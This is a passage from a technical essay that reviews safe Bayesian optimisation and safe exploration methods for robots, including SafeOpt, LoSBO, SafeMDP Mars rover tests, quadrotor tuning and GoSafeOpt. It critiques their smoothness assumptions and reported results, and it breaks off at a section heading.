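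| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 3.16 | 0.86 | 13.38 | 88.76 |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 (true norm) | 30.40 | 0 | 0 | 82.45 |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 | 68.34 | 0 | 0 | 76.69 |
| LoSBO | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 90.90 |

With B = 2.5, the average failure rate is below the permitted 1 per cent, so someone who tried the algorithm on a few typical functions would probably conclude that the guarantee held.

A cautious bound can also stop the robot from exploring. With the right bound, 30 per cent of the runs froze, and with twice the right bound 68 per cent did. These functions were smooth, and Fiedler and colleagues had placed every seed in the safe interval around the function's maximum. Because of this placement, performance stays high in the frozen rows even though the robot never leaves its seed. A designer must therefore guess the norm to within a small factor before taking any readings.

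Setting the lengthscale too long also caused safety violations. Fiedler and colleagues drew functions from Matérn kernels and gave the model a lengthscale four times too long. They report violations in 12.57 per cent of all runs, but only 943 violations in 10,000 runs (9.43 per cent) for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, because the average cannot exceed the worst case, so the experiment shows that violations occur but not how often. With the correct lengthscale, using a squared exponential kernel on functions from a Matérn kernel made essentially no difference to performance. They suspect that the lengthscale matters more than the type of kernel. That is a problem on flat ground, where fitting the lengthscale to the readings makes it longer. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* also cites work from 2019 in which wrong GP settings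 led to safety violations.

Fiedler and colleagues conclude from these results and the successful applications in the literature that SafeOpt-type algorithms are cautious in practice but do not enforce hard safety limits.

### LoSBO

Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO) certifies states from the raw readings, the noise limit E and the Lipschitz bound L. It uses the GP only to choose where to measure. Around a reading y, the lowest values consistent with E and L form a *Lipschitz cone*, with its tip at y − E and sides that fall at slope L. LoSBO certifies every state where the cone is at or above the threshold. If the reading is 1.5 above the threshold, E is 0.1 and L is 2 per metre, the safe radius is 0.7 metres. Each new reading adds another such region, and LoSBO never removes one.

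The proof assumes that the seed is safe. Every later measurement comes from the certified set, and a state enters that set only if E and L together imply that its true value is at least h. The proof does not use the GP's prediction or standard deviation, so a designer can change the kernel, refit the lengthscale or lower the multiplier during a run without affecting safety. But LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of finding the best reachable setting. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to explore in some pathological cases, though they found none in their tests.

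The noise must have a hard limit, which Gaussian noise lacks. Even with a correct limit, a state just above the threshold can produce a reading below it, and an operator may then stop the robot unnecessarily. Fiedler and colleagues therefore recommend considering an E of up to twice the true limit, and used twice the limit in their experiments.

LoSBO's proof guarantees zero violations whenever L and E are right, so the zero violations in these experiments are not independent evidence of its safety. Fiedler and colleagues always took L from the true function and added 10 per cent. They tested wrong norms, lengthscales and kernels, but no L that was too low. On the row of cells, an L of 0.2 sends LoSBO over the edge, just as it does SafeOpt. At a jump on continuous ground, no L is valid, because the function changes by a fixed amount over an arbitrarily short distance.

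The same holds for LoS-GP-UCB, a version for problems with more parameters. It uses the same cones but searches the certified regions directly, without a grid.

Tokmak and colleagues object that the noise limit and L are also unknown, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) defend the choice in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, an overview without new experiments. They write that control engineers can also get L from a high-fidelity simulation, but have to judge in each case whether to trust it. I think this is an advantage where a good simulation exists, but it doesn't help with an edge that the simulation leaves out.

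### Tuning a car's steering

Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, extended LoSBO to several safety limits at once and used it on a real Opel Astra. The state was a setting of the steering controller, with up to three parameters, and each measurement took one lap of a closed track at up to about 55 km/h. The car had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path and, after a simulated sideways error of 1 metre on the straight, turn at no more than 0.2 radians per second. A setting joined the certified set only if it passed the Lipschitz rule for both limits.

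For the simulations, Menn and colleagues estimated L from a grid of points and domain knowledge. They scaled every parameter to run from 0 to 1 and used an L of 10 for the path error and 3 for the turning rate, with an E of 0.1 for both. The margins can't exceed 2 metres for the path error and 0.2 radians per second for the turning rate, so the algorithm had to move in small steps. From any one reading, it could certify points at most 0.19 of a parameter's range away under the path-error limit, or 0.033 under the turning-rate limit.

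On the car, they set L from expert knowledge and the simulations. For the path error, L was 4 when they tuned one parameter and 10 when they tuned three. For the turning rate, it was 1.5 both times, half the value from the simulations. A lower L permits larger steps, so safety on the track depended on their judgement being right.

The car had no safety violations in 15 measurements with one parameter and 13 with three. Its tracking performance improved by 70 per cent in the first test and by about 28 per cent in the second. The simulations, with 100 runs for each version of the algorithm, had no violations either. But SafeOpt-MC, the version of SafeOpt for several limits, also had none in simulation, so the comparison can't show that LoSBO's rule prevented an accident.

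Because of a fault in the communication protocol, the optimiser also received some false measurements during the car tests. Menn and colleagues describe the method as robust to them, but the proof doesn't cover them, because a false measurement may be wrong by more than E. If it is too high, the optimiser can certify an unsafe setting as safe.

None of these tests included anything like an unforeseen cliff. Both safety measures are continuous quantities that can worsen gradually before the car leaves the track or starts to swerve. The designer can also try unsafe settings in simulation without danger, and so see how steeply safety falls past the limit.

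### Whether flat readings can bound the norm

Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm and estimate it from 1,000 random functions that agree with the readings. Each function has kernel bumps at the measured states, which make it match the readings, and others at random positions with random heights between −1 and 1. The algorithm discards the largest norms, just under 80 of them, and returns the next largest as the bound.

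As in the previous section, the true norm and the random ones must be independent draws from the same distribution, but here this must hold at every step, given the readings so far. Then, with 99 per cent confidence, the probability that the estimate is at least as large as the true norm is at least 90 per cent. Combined with a δ of 0.01 for the intervals, this gives a safety probability of about 89 per cent for the whole run, so with these settings the theorem allows about one run in nine to be unsafe.

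Tokmak and colleagues compared their algorithm with SafeOpt on an artificial function of norm 5. SafeOpt violated the safety threshold with the norm bound B set to 1 and missed the optimum with B set to 25, while the new algorithm stayed safe and found the optimum. They also trained controllers for six simulated robots, changed the simulation (by adding wind to a lunar lander, for example) and let the algorithms adjust the controllers. SafeOpt with a small norm bound often violated the safety limit, sometimes by crashing the lander, while their algorithm stayed safe on all six robots. Their algorithm also completed 30 trials safely on a real Furuta pendulum, which a motor balances by rotating a horizontal arm.

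A cliff behind flat ground is harder, because the readings before it can be the same as on ground that stays flat. Suppose two rows of cells both have readings of +1 in cells 0 to 5, but the second row drops at cell 6. With the same readings and designer's settings, the algorithm draws its random functions in the same way and gets the same range of estimates for both rows. If the estimate is large enough for the cliff, the robot freezes on both rows, since any valid bound stops it under a stationary kernel. If the estimate is too small, the robot may drive over the edge on the second row. More flat readings don't help, because they constrain the random functions further and tend to lower the estimate.

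The condition can hold exactly even when the estimate fails at almost every cliff. Suppose that 5 per cent of all rows with these readings end in a cliff, and that the designer's random functions have the same distribution as the real rows. About 50 of the 1,000 random functions then contain a cliff, and these have the largest norms. The algorithm discards the nearly 80 functions with the largest norms, so its bound is correct for the flat rows but too low for almost every row with a cliff. This is within the 10 per cent error that the theorem allows. The designer can choose a smaller error, but once the bound is high enough for the cliffs, the robot freezes.

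Flat readings alone can't satisfy the condition, because it concerns how often cliffs follow ground of this kind, and that has to be learned from other terrain.

A newer method has the same difficulty. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) infers the norm, or an upper bound on it, from how quickly the approximation error shrinks as data accumulate. On the row of cells, the smoothest function through the flat readings has a norm of 1.0 after one reading, 1.2 after three and 1.4 after six, with no sign that the norm could be 95. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) instead assumes that the designer knows the norm, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a known bound.

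### Smoothness from earlier tasks

Data from similar tasks might show how abruptly safety changes when the current readings can't. *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues, 2022) fits the GP's prior to such data, for example from the same robot under different conditions. Neural networks represent the prior mean and the kernel, and are trained to make the earlier data likely. A penalty keeps the result close to an ordinary GP where the earlier data are sparse. The method chooses that GP's lengthscale and variance by checking whether its confidence intervals are reliable and how narrow they are. On benchmark functions and a high-precision motion system, this made safe optimisation faster without compromising safety.

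The learned kernel need not be stationary, so it can represent an edge that lies in the same place in every task if the earlier data include readings from both sides of the edge. This would replace the boundary that the designer had to specify by hand in the changepoint example.

Rothfuss and colleagues assume that the earlier functions are representative of the current one, for instance that they are all independent draws from the same random process. A new kind of hazard breaks this assumption. Even if the assumption holds, a rare hazard can make the method fail because the earlier tasks may not include it. After 20 tasks without a cliff, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the proportion of tasks with a cliff is still about 14 per cent.

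The choice of data can also hide the hazard. Rothfuss and colleagues mention earlier runs of safe optimisation as a possible source of data, but if those runs succeeded, they contain no readings from beyond an edge. The intervals may then look reliable on all the earlier data and still be wrong one cell further on.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* allows a prior model from any source and uses B to limit the difference between that model and the truth. For a robot on the row of cells, a prior model would help only if it put the edge in exactly the right place. If it puts the edge one cell too far out, it is correct in cells 0 to 5 and wrong by 2 in cell 6. That difference has a norm of about 95, as large as the norm of the cliff.

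## A Mars rover on terrain with slopes and a crater

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in 2016 on a simulated Mars rover. They took the terrain heights from a digital model of the Martian surface based on images from HiRISE, a camera on the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter. The terrain includes a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover can enter but not leave. The rover explored most of the safe ground without taking an unsafe action. But the safety function in this test limits only climbing, so the result is weaker evidence about cliffs than it appears to be.

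### The test

The map measured 120 by 70 metres, in one-metre cells. The rover could move up, down, left or right. Turchetta and colleagues modelled it on the Mars Science Laboratory, which can climb slopes of up to 30° and can drive 20 metres before it can receive new instructions from Earth. They attached safety to the move and not to the cell. For a move from s to a neighbouring cell s′, with H the height of the ground,

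r(s, s′) = H(s) − H(s′), h = −tan(25°) × 1 m = −0.466 m.

A move is safe if the rover climbs no more than 47 cm. A 30° slope rises 58 cm over one metre, so the threshold leaves a margin of 11 cm.

The Gaussian process modelled the heights. The difference between two heights is also normally distributed, so the same model gives a prediction and a standard deviation for the safety of each move. The kernel was a Matérn with ν = 5/2 and a lengthscale of 14.5 metres. The standard deviation was 10 metres for the prior on height and 0.075 metres for the measurement noise.

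The rover started on fairly level ground, with the hill and the crater in two corners of the map. Each strategy ran for 525 iterations or until its first unsafe action. SafeMDP explored over 80 per cent of the area the rover could safely reach, attempted no unsafe climb and stayed out of the crater. It takes one reading per iteration, so it had 525 readings for a map of 8,400 cells and must have estimated much of the terrain from readings in other cells.

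Four other strategies did worse. One measured the most uncertain safe move, whether or not the reading could enlarge the certified set. It was safe but covered only a small part of the area. The version without returnability soon had no safe path to its next target. A version without the safety threshold drove across the boundary of the crater and later attempted an unsafe climb. It checked for a way back only on a map of possible moves that treats Mars as flat, where every cell is reachable from every other. Random moves also ended in an unsafe action. On this map, the rover needed both the threshold and returnability.

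### Settings that depart from the theorem

Turchetta and colleagues fixed βₜ at 2, which gives a multiplier of √2, or 1.41. Even if the model is exactly right, a move that only just qualifies has an 8 per cent chance of being too steep. L was not used to certify moves, so their safety depended entirely on the GP and this multiplier.

They also tuned the kernel's settings. They write that the one-metre grid made this necessary for both safety and satisfactory exploration, and that a finer grid would have allowed more cautious values. The one-metre grid did leave little room for caution. With one reading in the rover's current cell and one in the cell behind it, the standard deviation of the next step in the same direction is 0.22 metres. The algorithm can certify a level step only if the multiplier times 0.22 is at most 0.466, so the multiplier can't exceed about 2.1. With a multiplier of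 3, the rover would have to wait for repeated readings or readings from neighbouring rows. With the theorem's multiplier, which was above 100 in the earlier example, the rover would not move at all.

The record of no safety violations therefore comes from one tuned configuration on one map. Unlike a researcher working with a stored map, a rover on unmapped ground can't try again after a bad run.

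### What the model expects of a one-metre step

The lengthscale of 14.5 metres may suggest that the model expects gentle ground, but the large prior deviation of the heights makes up for it. For this kernel, the correlation between two heights at distance d is

ρ(d) = (1 + a + a²/3) e⁻ᵃ, with a = √5 d/λ.

For points one metre apart, a is 0.154 and ρ is 0.99606, so the standard deviation of the height difference is √(2 × 10² × (1 − 0.99606)) = 0.89 metres. Under the model, before any readings, a one-metre step has a 30 per cent chance of being too steep to climb and a 26 per cent chance of going up or down by more than a metre. The model therefore allows for scarps, short steep faces where the ground breaks off.

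Two readings can be enough to bring the model's probability of a height change of more than a metre in the next step below 1 in 100,000. A reading in the current cell alone leaves the standard deviation of that change at 0.89 metres, because it reveals the height of the ground but not its slope. A second reading, one cell behind, cuts the standard deviation to 0.22 metres. If both readings are level and equal to the prior mean, the model predicts a level step, with a climb of at most 0.32 metres at the multiplier of 1.41, and the algorithm certifies the move.

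A third reading, one cell further back, lowers the standard deviation only from 0.225 to 0.217 metres. A long flat approach therefore produces much less false confidence with this kernel than the row of cells did with the squared exponential, but two readings are still enough for an accident. If the next cell is a metre higher, its true height is 4.5 standard deviations from the prediction, and the rover drives into the wall. If it is five metres lower, the difference is 22 standard deviations.

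A rim that steepens gradually is much easier to handle. Suppose the rover's last move took it down 30 cm, a 17° slope that it can climb back up. The model predicts that the next move would take it down another 29 cm, but the climb back could be as much as 61 cm, which is over the limit. Unless there is another certified way back, the rover stays where it is. Something like this presumably kept the rover out of the crater. Turchetta and colleagues report that some moves closer to the crater were also safe, but that certifying them would have required more data.

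### A drop of any size counts as safe

The safety function H(s) − H(s′) is positive whenever the rover goes down, and it increases with the depth of the fall. A five-metre drop has a value of +5, far above the threshold of −0.47, so the safety value never keeps the rover out of the crater. The returnability requirement keeps it out, because no certified path leads back from the crater.

This makes sense for a slope that the rover can descend intact. At a cliff, the fall does the damage, but SafeMDP assumes that the rover reaches the next cell in working order, however far it falls. Returnability helps only because a rover usually can't climb back up a cliff. Suppose a gentle ramp runs down beside a five-metre scarp, and the model has every height exactly right. The ramp gives the rover a certified path back from the foot of the scarp, so SafeMDP also certifies the move over the edge. Because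 the algorithm looks for the shortest safe path, it will send the rover over the edge whenever that is shorter than taking the ramp.

Without a ramp, the returnability check protects the rover only if the model predicts the drop. If the readings are level up to the edge, the check fails, as it did on the row of cells, because it uses the same predictions as the safety check.

A designer can fix the ramp case by also limiting how far the ground may fall in one move, which needs no new smoothness assumption because the GP still models the heights. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) used such a limit in a rover test on a 40 by 30 grid of HiRISE terrain. It treated any cell with a slope above 25° as unsafe, whichever way the rover crosses it. The kernel settings were almost the same as in 2016, with a lengthscale of 15 metres. A limit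 in both directions makes the fall count as damage, but it doesn't help the rover foresee an edge after level readings.

### The earlier test with 20-metre cells

The idea of returnability is older than SafeMDP. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate it with skiers who avoid a slope into a valley with no lift back up. They call a plan safe if, when the operator recalls the robot, some return plan gets it home with at least a chosen probability. A single return plan must work across the environments the robot considers possible, because the robot could know that a way back exists without knowing which way it is.

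Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of safety suits a cliff better than the height rule does. In SafeMDP the robot knows the effect of each move, but in their method it is uncertain. One possible effect is that the robot breaks, as in their example of a helicopter that can't recover from a crash. A broken rover can't drive up a ramp, so a plan that includes the fall would be unsafe if the robot assigns the damage a high enough probability. But deciding whether any safe plan exists is NP-hard in general, so they impose a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. According to Turchetta and colleagues, this still means solving a large linear program at every step.

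Moldovan and Abbeel also tested their method on Martian terrain. Turchetta and colleagues write that the earlier test used 20-metre cells, and that SafeMDP could explore well without subsampling or smoothing the data. Large cells can hide cliffs. Over 20 metres, a 25° limit allows a height difference of 9.3 metres, so a vertical five-metre scarp passes as a 14° slope. A coarse map makes the smoothness assumption easier to meet because it removes real cliffs from the data. One-metre cells have the same problem on a smaller scale, since a vertical 45 cm ledge passes as a 24° slope.

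### A known Lipschitz constant on Martian terrain

In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) replace the GP with a weighted average of nearby readings, which can be updated in constant time. Their algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, keeps SafeMDP's Lipschitz rule and returnability requirement. It needs a known Lipschitz constant L, but no bound on a kernel norm. The average can be wrong by up to L times the averaging radius, plus a noise term that shrinks with more readings.

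Murali and colleagues tested CoLSAFE-MDP on a 40 by 40 grid of HiRISE terrain around a crater. A cell's safety value was minus the tangent of its slope, and the slope limit was 29°. About a sixth of the cells were unsafe. CoLSAFE-MDP had no violations, while the GP method of Wachi and Sui had one while expanding its safe set. The exploration phase took 0.8 seconds for CoLSAFE-MDP and 10.7 for the GP method. Murali and colleagues also report that CoLSAFE-MDP certified nearly three times as many safe states, 1,979 against 674. But the grid has only 1,600 cells, so 1,979 can't be the number of safe cells, and the comparison is unreliable.

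This test comes closer to an abrupt hazard than the one in 2016, because steep ground is unsafe in both directions. But Murali and colleagues reused L = 0.08 from their tests on random grids and report no check that the terrain satisfied it. This L is valid only if the ground takes at least seven cells to steepen from level to 29°. If part of the crater's rim steepens faster than that, the theorem doesn't apply there, and the absence of violations was due to luck or to caution elsewhere in the algorithm.

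An L large enough to be valid at a scarp would stop the rover from exploring, even on level ground. The test used an averaging radius of one cell. Even after unlimited readings on level ground, the lower bound there is −L, and the bound for the next cell is lower by another L. The algorithm can therefore expand only if 2L is at most tan(29°), or 0.55. A valid L is too large for this if the ground anywhere goes from level to more than about 15.5° within one cell.

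All three of these HiRISE tests, from 2016, 2020 and 2026, used terrain near 30° south and 202° east, so they cover only a small part of Mars.

### Hazards that give a warning

The rover in these tests always moves as planned, but a real one may skid. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to robots whose moves are partly random. In the version for grids, every cell where the robot might land must be safe, and the robot must be able to get back from it despite further skids. The version for continuous space doesn't guarantee that the robot can get back. Both versions still assume that the safety function has a bounded RKHS norm.

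Their simulated ground robot crosses a field with unsafe regions that they describe as craters, quicksand or landmines. Here high values are dangerous, and the limit is 4. Within a cut-off radius, each hazard adds

1/(d² + 1/c),

where d is the distance to its centre and c is the value at the centre. The value for a single hazard stays below 1 at a distance of 1 and can pass 4 only within a distance of 0.5. The function does jump at the cut-off radius, but if the radius is 2, the jump is less than 0.25 and happens well inside the safe range. As long as the cut-off lies far enough out, a robot that moves in steps of 0.25 or 0.5 gets rising readings before it reaches danger. This describes a mine with a proximity sensor. A mine that the robot detects only by driving over it would give no such readings.

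In separate tests, a simulated robot arm had to push its way past objects without tipping any by more than 18°. An object's tipping angle stays at zero until the arm touches it. Shinde and colleagues therefore added a cost that rises as the arm approaches, to give the GP "a regular change in safety". This cost indicates that an object is near, but not whether it is stable.

The table compares Shinde and colleagues' method with GoOSE, a 2019 successor to SafeMDP that ignores randomness in the moves. They adapted GoOSE to check each intended move and replan if necessary.

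| Test | Method | Reached the goal | Violated the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot on a grid, 80 runs | GoOSE | 35% | 65% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% |
| Ground robot in continuous space, 425 runs | GoOSE | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| | The same, with a falling multiplier | 88.5% | 9.9% |
| Robot arm, 55 runs | GoOSE, adapted to objects | 36.4% | 50.9% |
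| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 81.8% | 3.6% |
| | The same, assuming more randomness | 76.4% | 0% |

Accounting for skids clearly prevented many accidents. On the grid, the robot made its intended move only 35 per cent of the time and otherwise moved diagonally, yet it never violated the limit. But in continuous space, nearly 7 per cent of runs were unsafe even though the hazards came with a warning. Shinde and colleagues attribute this mainly to poor GP settings. Another version lowers the multiplier by 1 per cent whenever the robot finds nowhere new to go, down to a minimum of 1.45. More runs then reach the goal, but more of them are unsafe. The reduction is meant to restart stalled exploration, but at an unseen cliff it would remove the caution that was keeping the robot back.

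One of the paper's methods for choosing the lengthscale was to sample the whole field densely beforehand and maximise the likelihood. This gave lengthscales so short that the robot became too cautious, the opposite of what happened with the flat readings on the row of cells. The results differed because these samples included the hazards, which a robot exploring unknown ground can't safely sample.

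Tipping is the most abrupt hazard in these tests, since an object past its balance point falls by itself. But most objects of the simulated shape, 20 cm tall with a radius of 5 cm, reach the 18° limit before that point. One with its centre of mass halfway up balances until about 27°. The arm can therefore push an object a little, measure the tilt and stop before the object starts to fall. Shinde and colleagues also tried the method on a real arm with weighted Pringles cans. The arm reached the far side of the table in both arrangements without tipping a can beyond the limit, while a controller that headed straight for the goal knocked cans over.

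## Robot controllers that crash at some parameter settings

The cans in the robot arm test tilted before they fell, so the arm could measure how close it was to danger. Such a warning sign is harder to find when a robot tunes its own controller. Here a state is a combination of *gains*, the numbers that set how strongly the controller reacts to an error. Each measurement takes a whole trial on the robot, and a cliff is a small change in gains that makes the robot fall.

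### Why a continuous controller has an edge

A controller's commands can vary smoothly with its gains while the outcome changes abruptly. Suppose a robot balances a pole that starts 1° from upright, and that after t seconds the pole leans by

1° × e^((5 − k)t),

where k is the gain. A trial lasts 10 seconds and fails if the lean passes 30°. At any gain above 5 the pole returns to upright, so the largest lean is the 1° it started with. At a gain of 4.8 the largest lean is 7°, at 4.7 it is 20°, and at 4.6 the trial fails. Judged by the largest lean, gains of 8, 6 and 5.1 are equally safe, and the whole decline takes place between 5 and 4.66.

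In a 60-second trial, the decline happens between gains of 5 and 4.94, and the slope at the limit is 1,800° per unit of gain, compared with 300° in the short trial. A Lipschitz constant found in short trials will therefore be too low for long ones.

The pole's recovery time gives an earlier warning. Its lean takes 2.3 seconds to shrink to a tenth of its size at a gain of 6, 4.6 seconds at 5.5 and 23 seconds at 5.1. So the same trials can give a safety function with a cliff or one that declines well in advance, depending on what the engineer records.

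Contact with the ground also makes safety change abruptly. At one gain, a walking robot's foot clears a step by a millimetre. At a slightly lower gain, the foot catches the step and the robot trips. The clearance shrinks gradually as the gain approaches that point, but this gives warning only if the robot measures it.

If the operator records only whether the robot fell, every safe setting gets the same score, however close it is to the edge of the safe region, so the operator cannot locate the edge without crashes. With a single gain, the operator can repeatedly try the midpoint between the closest settings known to be safe and unsafe. This locates the edge to within 1 per cent of the range in seven trials, about half of which crash on average. With several gains, the edge is a curve or a surface, which takes many more trials to map.

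### A quadrotor and its safety measure

Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a small quadrotor, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, with a version of SafeOpt that certifies settings from the GP alone, using a multiplier of 2. In each 5-second trial, the quadrotor had to move one metre. Its linear controller had two gains, each between −0.6 and 0.1, a range the researchers deliberately chose to include positive values that were certain to cause a crash. The performance score was also the safety function, so a setting was unsafe if it performed much worse than the initial one. In 30 trials the algorithm found a fast, smooth response and tried no unsafe setting.

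The score suited the method because it summed the weighted squares of position error, speed, tilt, rate of rotation and control effort over the whole trial, so a quadrotor that begins to overshoot or sway scores worse well before it crashes. Berkenkamp and colleagues expected the score to be roughly quadratic in the gains. They also chose a lengthscale of 0.05, a fourteenth of each gain's range, which kept the steps small.

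They then tuned a nonlinear controller for the same manoeuvre, this time with a score that measured only the distance from the target position. More aggressive settings reached the target sooner and so scored better, but they also amplified sensor noise, which can make a quadrotor crash. With this score as the only safety function, the algorithm moved from a time constant of 0.9 to values as low as 0.3 (lower is more aggressive), and the experiment ended in a serious crash. This is worse than the flat readings on the row of cells, because here the readings improved as the settings got closer to those that cause a crash.

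Berkenkamp and colleagues then added a second safety function, which limited the quadrotor's rate of rotation to 0.5 radians per second. A quadrotor that oscillates around its target rotates fast, so its rate of rotation rises before a crash. With the extra limit, the algorithm stopped expanding the set of settings it considered safe before it violated either constraint. The margin was usually below 0.1, because the manoeuvre is difficult at less than 0.4 radians per second. The model assumed measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so a setting with a margin of 0.1 needs about five readings at that setting before its lower bound reaches the threshold, although readings at nearby settings also help.

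They also flew the quadrotor in a circle and used its speed as a *context*, an input that the model includes but the optimiser doesn't choose. Starting from data at 1 metre per second, the algorithm reached 1.8 metres per second without trying an unsafe setting. In all the successful tests, an engineer had found a quantity that worsened gradually, like the path error in the LoSBO car tests.

### Learning from crashes

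A crash sometimes leaves no usable measurement. For example, a robot that falls while learning to jump has no meaningful jump height, so engineers often enter an arbitrary penalty instead. In *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020) treat the reward as undefined where the robot fails. Their method is for robots that can survive a crash, and it doesn't try to prevent every crash.

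The method uses an ordinary GP to predict the reward, trained only on successful trials, and a second model to predict a quantity that can cause a crash when it is too high, such as motor current. The second model is given the measured value after a success, but after a failure it is given only the fact that the value was above some limit c, with all values above c equally likely. A failure therefore raises the prediction around the failed setting, over a distance that depends on the kernel's lengthscale.

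The limit c is also unknown, so the algorithm estimates it together with the kernel's settings. The estimate must be higher than the worst value measured in any successful trial. The probability that a setting x succeeds is then

Φ((c − μ(x))/σ(x)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The algorithm multiplies this probability by the expected improvement in reward and tries the setting with the highest product. A setting with a 50 per cent chance of a crash therefore beats a certainly safe one if its expected improvement is more than twice as large.

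Marco and colleagues tested the method on Solo, a light four-legged robot with eight motors. They tuned four gains to make it jump as high as possible. Higher jumps need more current, and too much current makes the voltage drop. The drop triggers a safe mode that shuts down all the motors, so the robot lands badly. The boundary between safe and unsafe gains therefore comes from a protective circuit. They trained the second model on the sum of the peak currents in the eight motors.

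Marco and colleagues report 10 failures in 50 trials, which occurred at high gains. The best jump raised the robot's body to 0.784 metres, compared with 0.65 metres after manual tuning in earlier work. They call this a 34 per cent improvement, which is correct if measured from the body's resting height of 0.25 metres. The jump drew about 104 amperes, close to the method's estimated limit of 112, so a more cautious search might have missed it.

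The estimated limit needs a margin if it is to serve as a safety threshold, because no failed jump gave a reading of the current. In simulated tests with a known limit, the estimates were on average slightly too high, so unsafe settings could pass as safe. Marco and colleagues attribute this to their prior, which places the limit somewhat above the worst value seen in a successful trial.

In simulations on a function of two parameters with separate safe regions, 79 per cent of the trials with crash constraints were safe. All of SafeOpt's trials were safe, but it never left the region it started in.

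*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) replaces the numerical score with a person who watches two trials, picks the better one and reports any crash. For every crashed setting, the algorithm adds artificial comparisons in which that setting loses to each successful one. This lowers the model's predictions around the crashed setting and makes further trials there less likely. On synthetic functions, the method reduced crashes by 63 per cent compared with the same kind of optimisation without crash reports.

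They also used the method on three real robots: a quadcopter doing backflips, a Furuta pendulum swinging up, and a balancing unicycle robot that drove a figure of eight and a ramp. The method has no safety guarantee, and as with Solo, the robot learns where the safe settings end by crashing. The definition of a crash excludes failures that leave the robot unrecoverable, and at least one of the first two trials must succeed.

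### Safe regions that SafeOpt cannot reach

A robot may balance well with low gains and with high gains but fall with gains in between. If SafeOpt starts at the low gains, it can't cross this gap. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) points out that SafeOpt treats each trial as a black box, as if a bad setting caused a failure immediately. A real robot takes time to fall, and another controller may be able to prevent the fall. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) similarly criticises safe Bayesian optimisation for typically ignoring the sequential structure of the problem.

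GoSafe therefore learns which settings are safe from which starting states, where a state is the robot's current positions and speeds. The algorithm first runs SafeOpt from the normal starting state. It then varies the starting state as well, to learn from which states a certified setting can still keep the robot safe. After that, it tries uncertified settings and monitors the robot throughout each trial. If the robot reaches the border of the states from which a safe setting is known, GoSafe switches to that setting, the *backup controller*. If the trial ends without a switch, the new setting joins the certified safe set, and SafeOpt can explore around it.

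If GoSafe switches to a backup during a trial, the setting it was trying might still have been safe. GoSafe stores that setting and can try it again if the set of states with a known backup later grows enough that the state where it switched is no longer at the set's border.

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a real Furuta pendulum, tuning two gains while the pole was upright. The pole and the horizontal arm both had to stay within 90° of their central positions. GoSafe spent 20 trials on ordinary SafeOpt and 100 on varying the starting state before it began the wider search. It stopped most trials in that search early, but eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. They ran the whole algorithm several times, and the pole never dropped.

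Expected improvement with constraints (EIC), a method without a backup, found a similar controller after 28 trials and 10 failures in one run, and after 18 trials and 7 failures in another. The comparison is uneven because Baumann and colleagues gave EIC a lengthscale ten times as long so that it would explore faster, but it still gives a rough idea of the trade-off between failures and trials. GoSafe avoided every fall but needed over a hundred additional trials to find a slightly better controller than SafeOpt's.

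### Backups from earlier trials

Exploring starting states becomes impractical when a state has more than about three dimensions. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by reusing the states that the robot passes through in safe trials. A setting that kept the robot safe for a whole trial will also keep it safe when started from any state along the way, provided that what happens next depends only on the current state. Each safe trial therefore provides a backup setting for every state measured during it.

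During a trial with an uncertified setting, GoSafeOpt lets the robot continue as long as some stored backup a′, recorded in state x′, satisfies

l(a′) ≥ L (d(x, x′) + D).

Here l(a′) is the lower bound on the backup's safety margin, x is the robot's current state, L limits how much the margin can change with the state, and D is the furthest the state can move between two measurements. If no backup satisfies the condition, the robot switches to the one with the largest remaining margin.

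For example, suppose a backup keeps a robot arm at least 10 cm from a wall, L is 1 and the arm can move at most 1 cm between measurements. The arm may continue until it is measured more than 9 cm from the nearest state recorded for that backup. It has then moved at most 1 cm since the last measurement within that limit, and D allows for that movement, so the backup can still keep the arm off the wall.

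Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a Franka Emika Panda, a seven-joint robot arm. The arm had to follow a path close to a wall while the algorithm tuned three stiffness values. The robot measured its state 250 times a second and checked for a safe backup 100 times a second. It had no safety violations in three runs of 50 trials. In one illustrated trial, the uncertified setting steered the arm towards the wall and the backup turned it away. The final controller was stiffer than the manufacturer's and followed the path more accurately.

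SafeOptSwarm, a version of SafeOpt for more parameters, also had no violations on the arm, though its controllers performed worse. Even if the 150 trials with GoSafeOpt were independent, they would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 2 per cent. In one simulated task, 99.9 per cent of the trials were safe, or about four unsafe trials in 4,000. All the unsafe trials happened during the ordinary SafeOpt stage, which has no backup. In a second simulated task, GoSafeOpt had no unsafe trials, while EIC had more than 15 on average.

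This method suits an arm near a wall because the arm's distance from the wall changes gradually, and the arm can move away without losing its balance. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* also used a Franka arm for its 2025 hardware test, in which the arm had to reach a point without hitting an obstacle. The Lipschitz constant was assumed to be 1.75.

### When the backup comes too late

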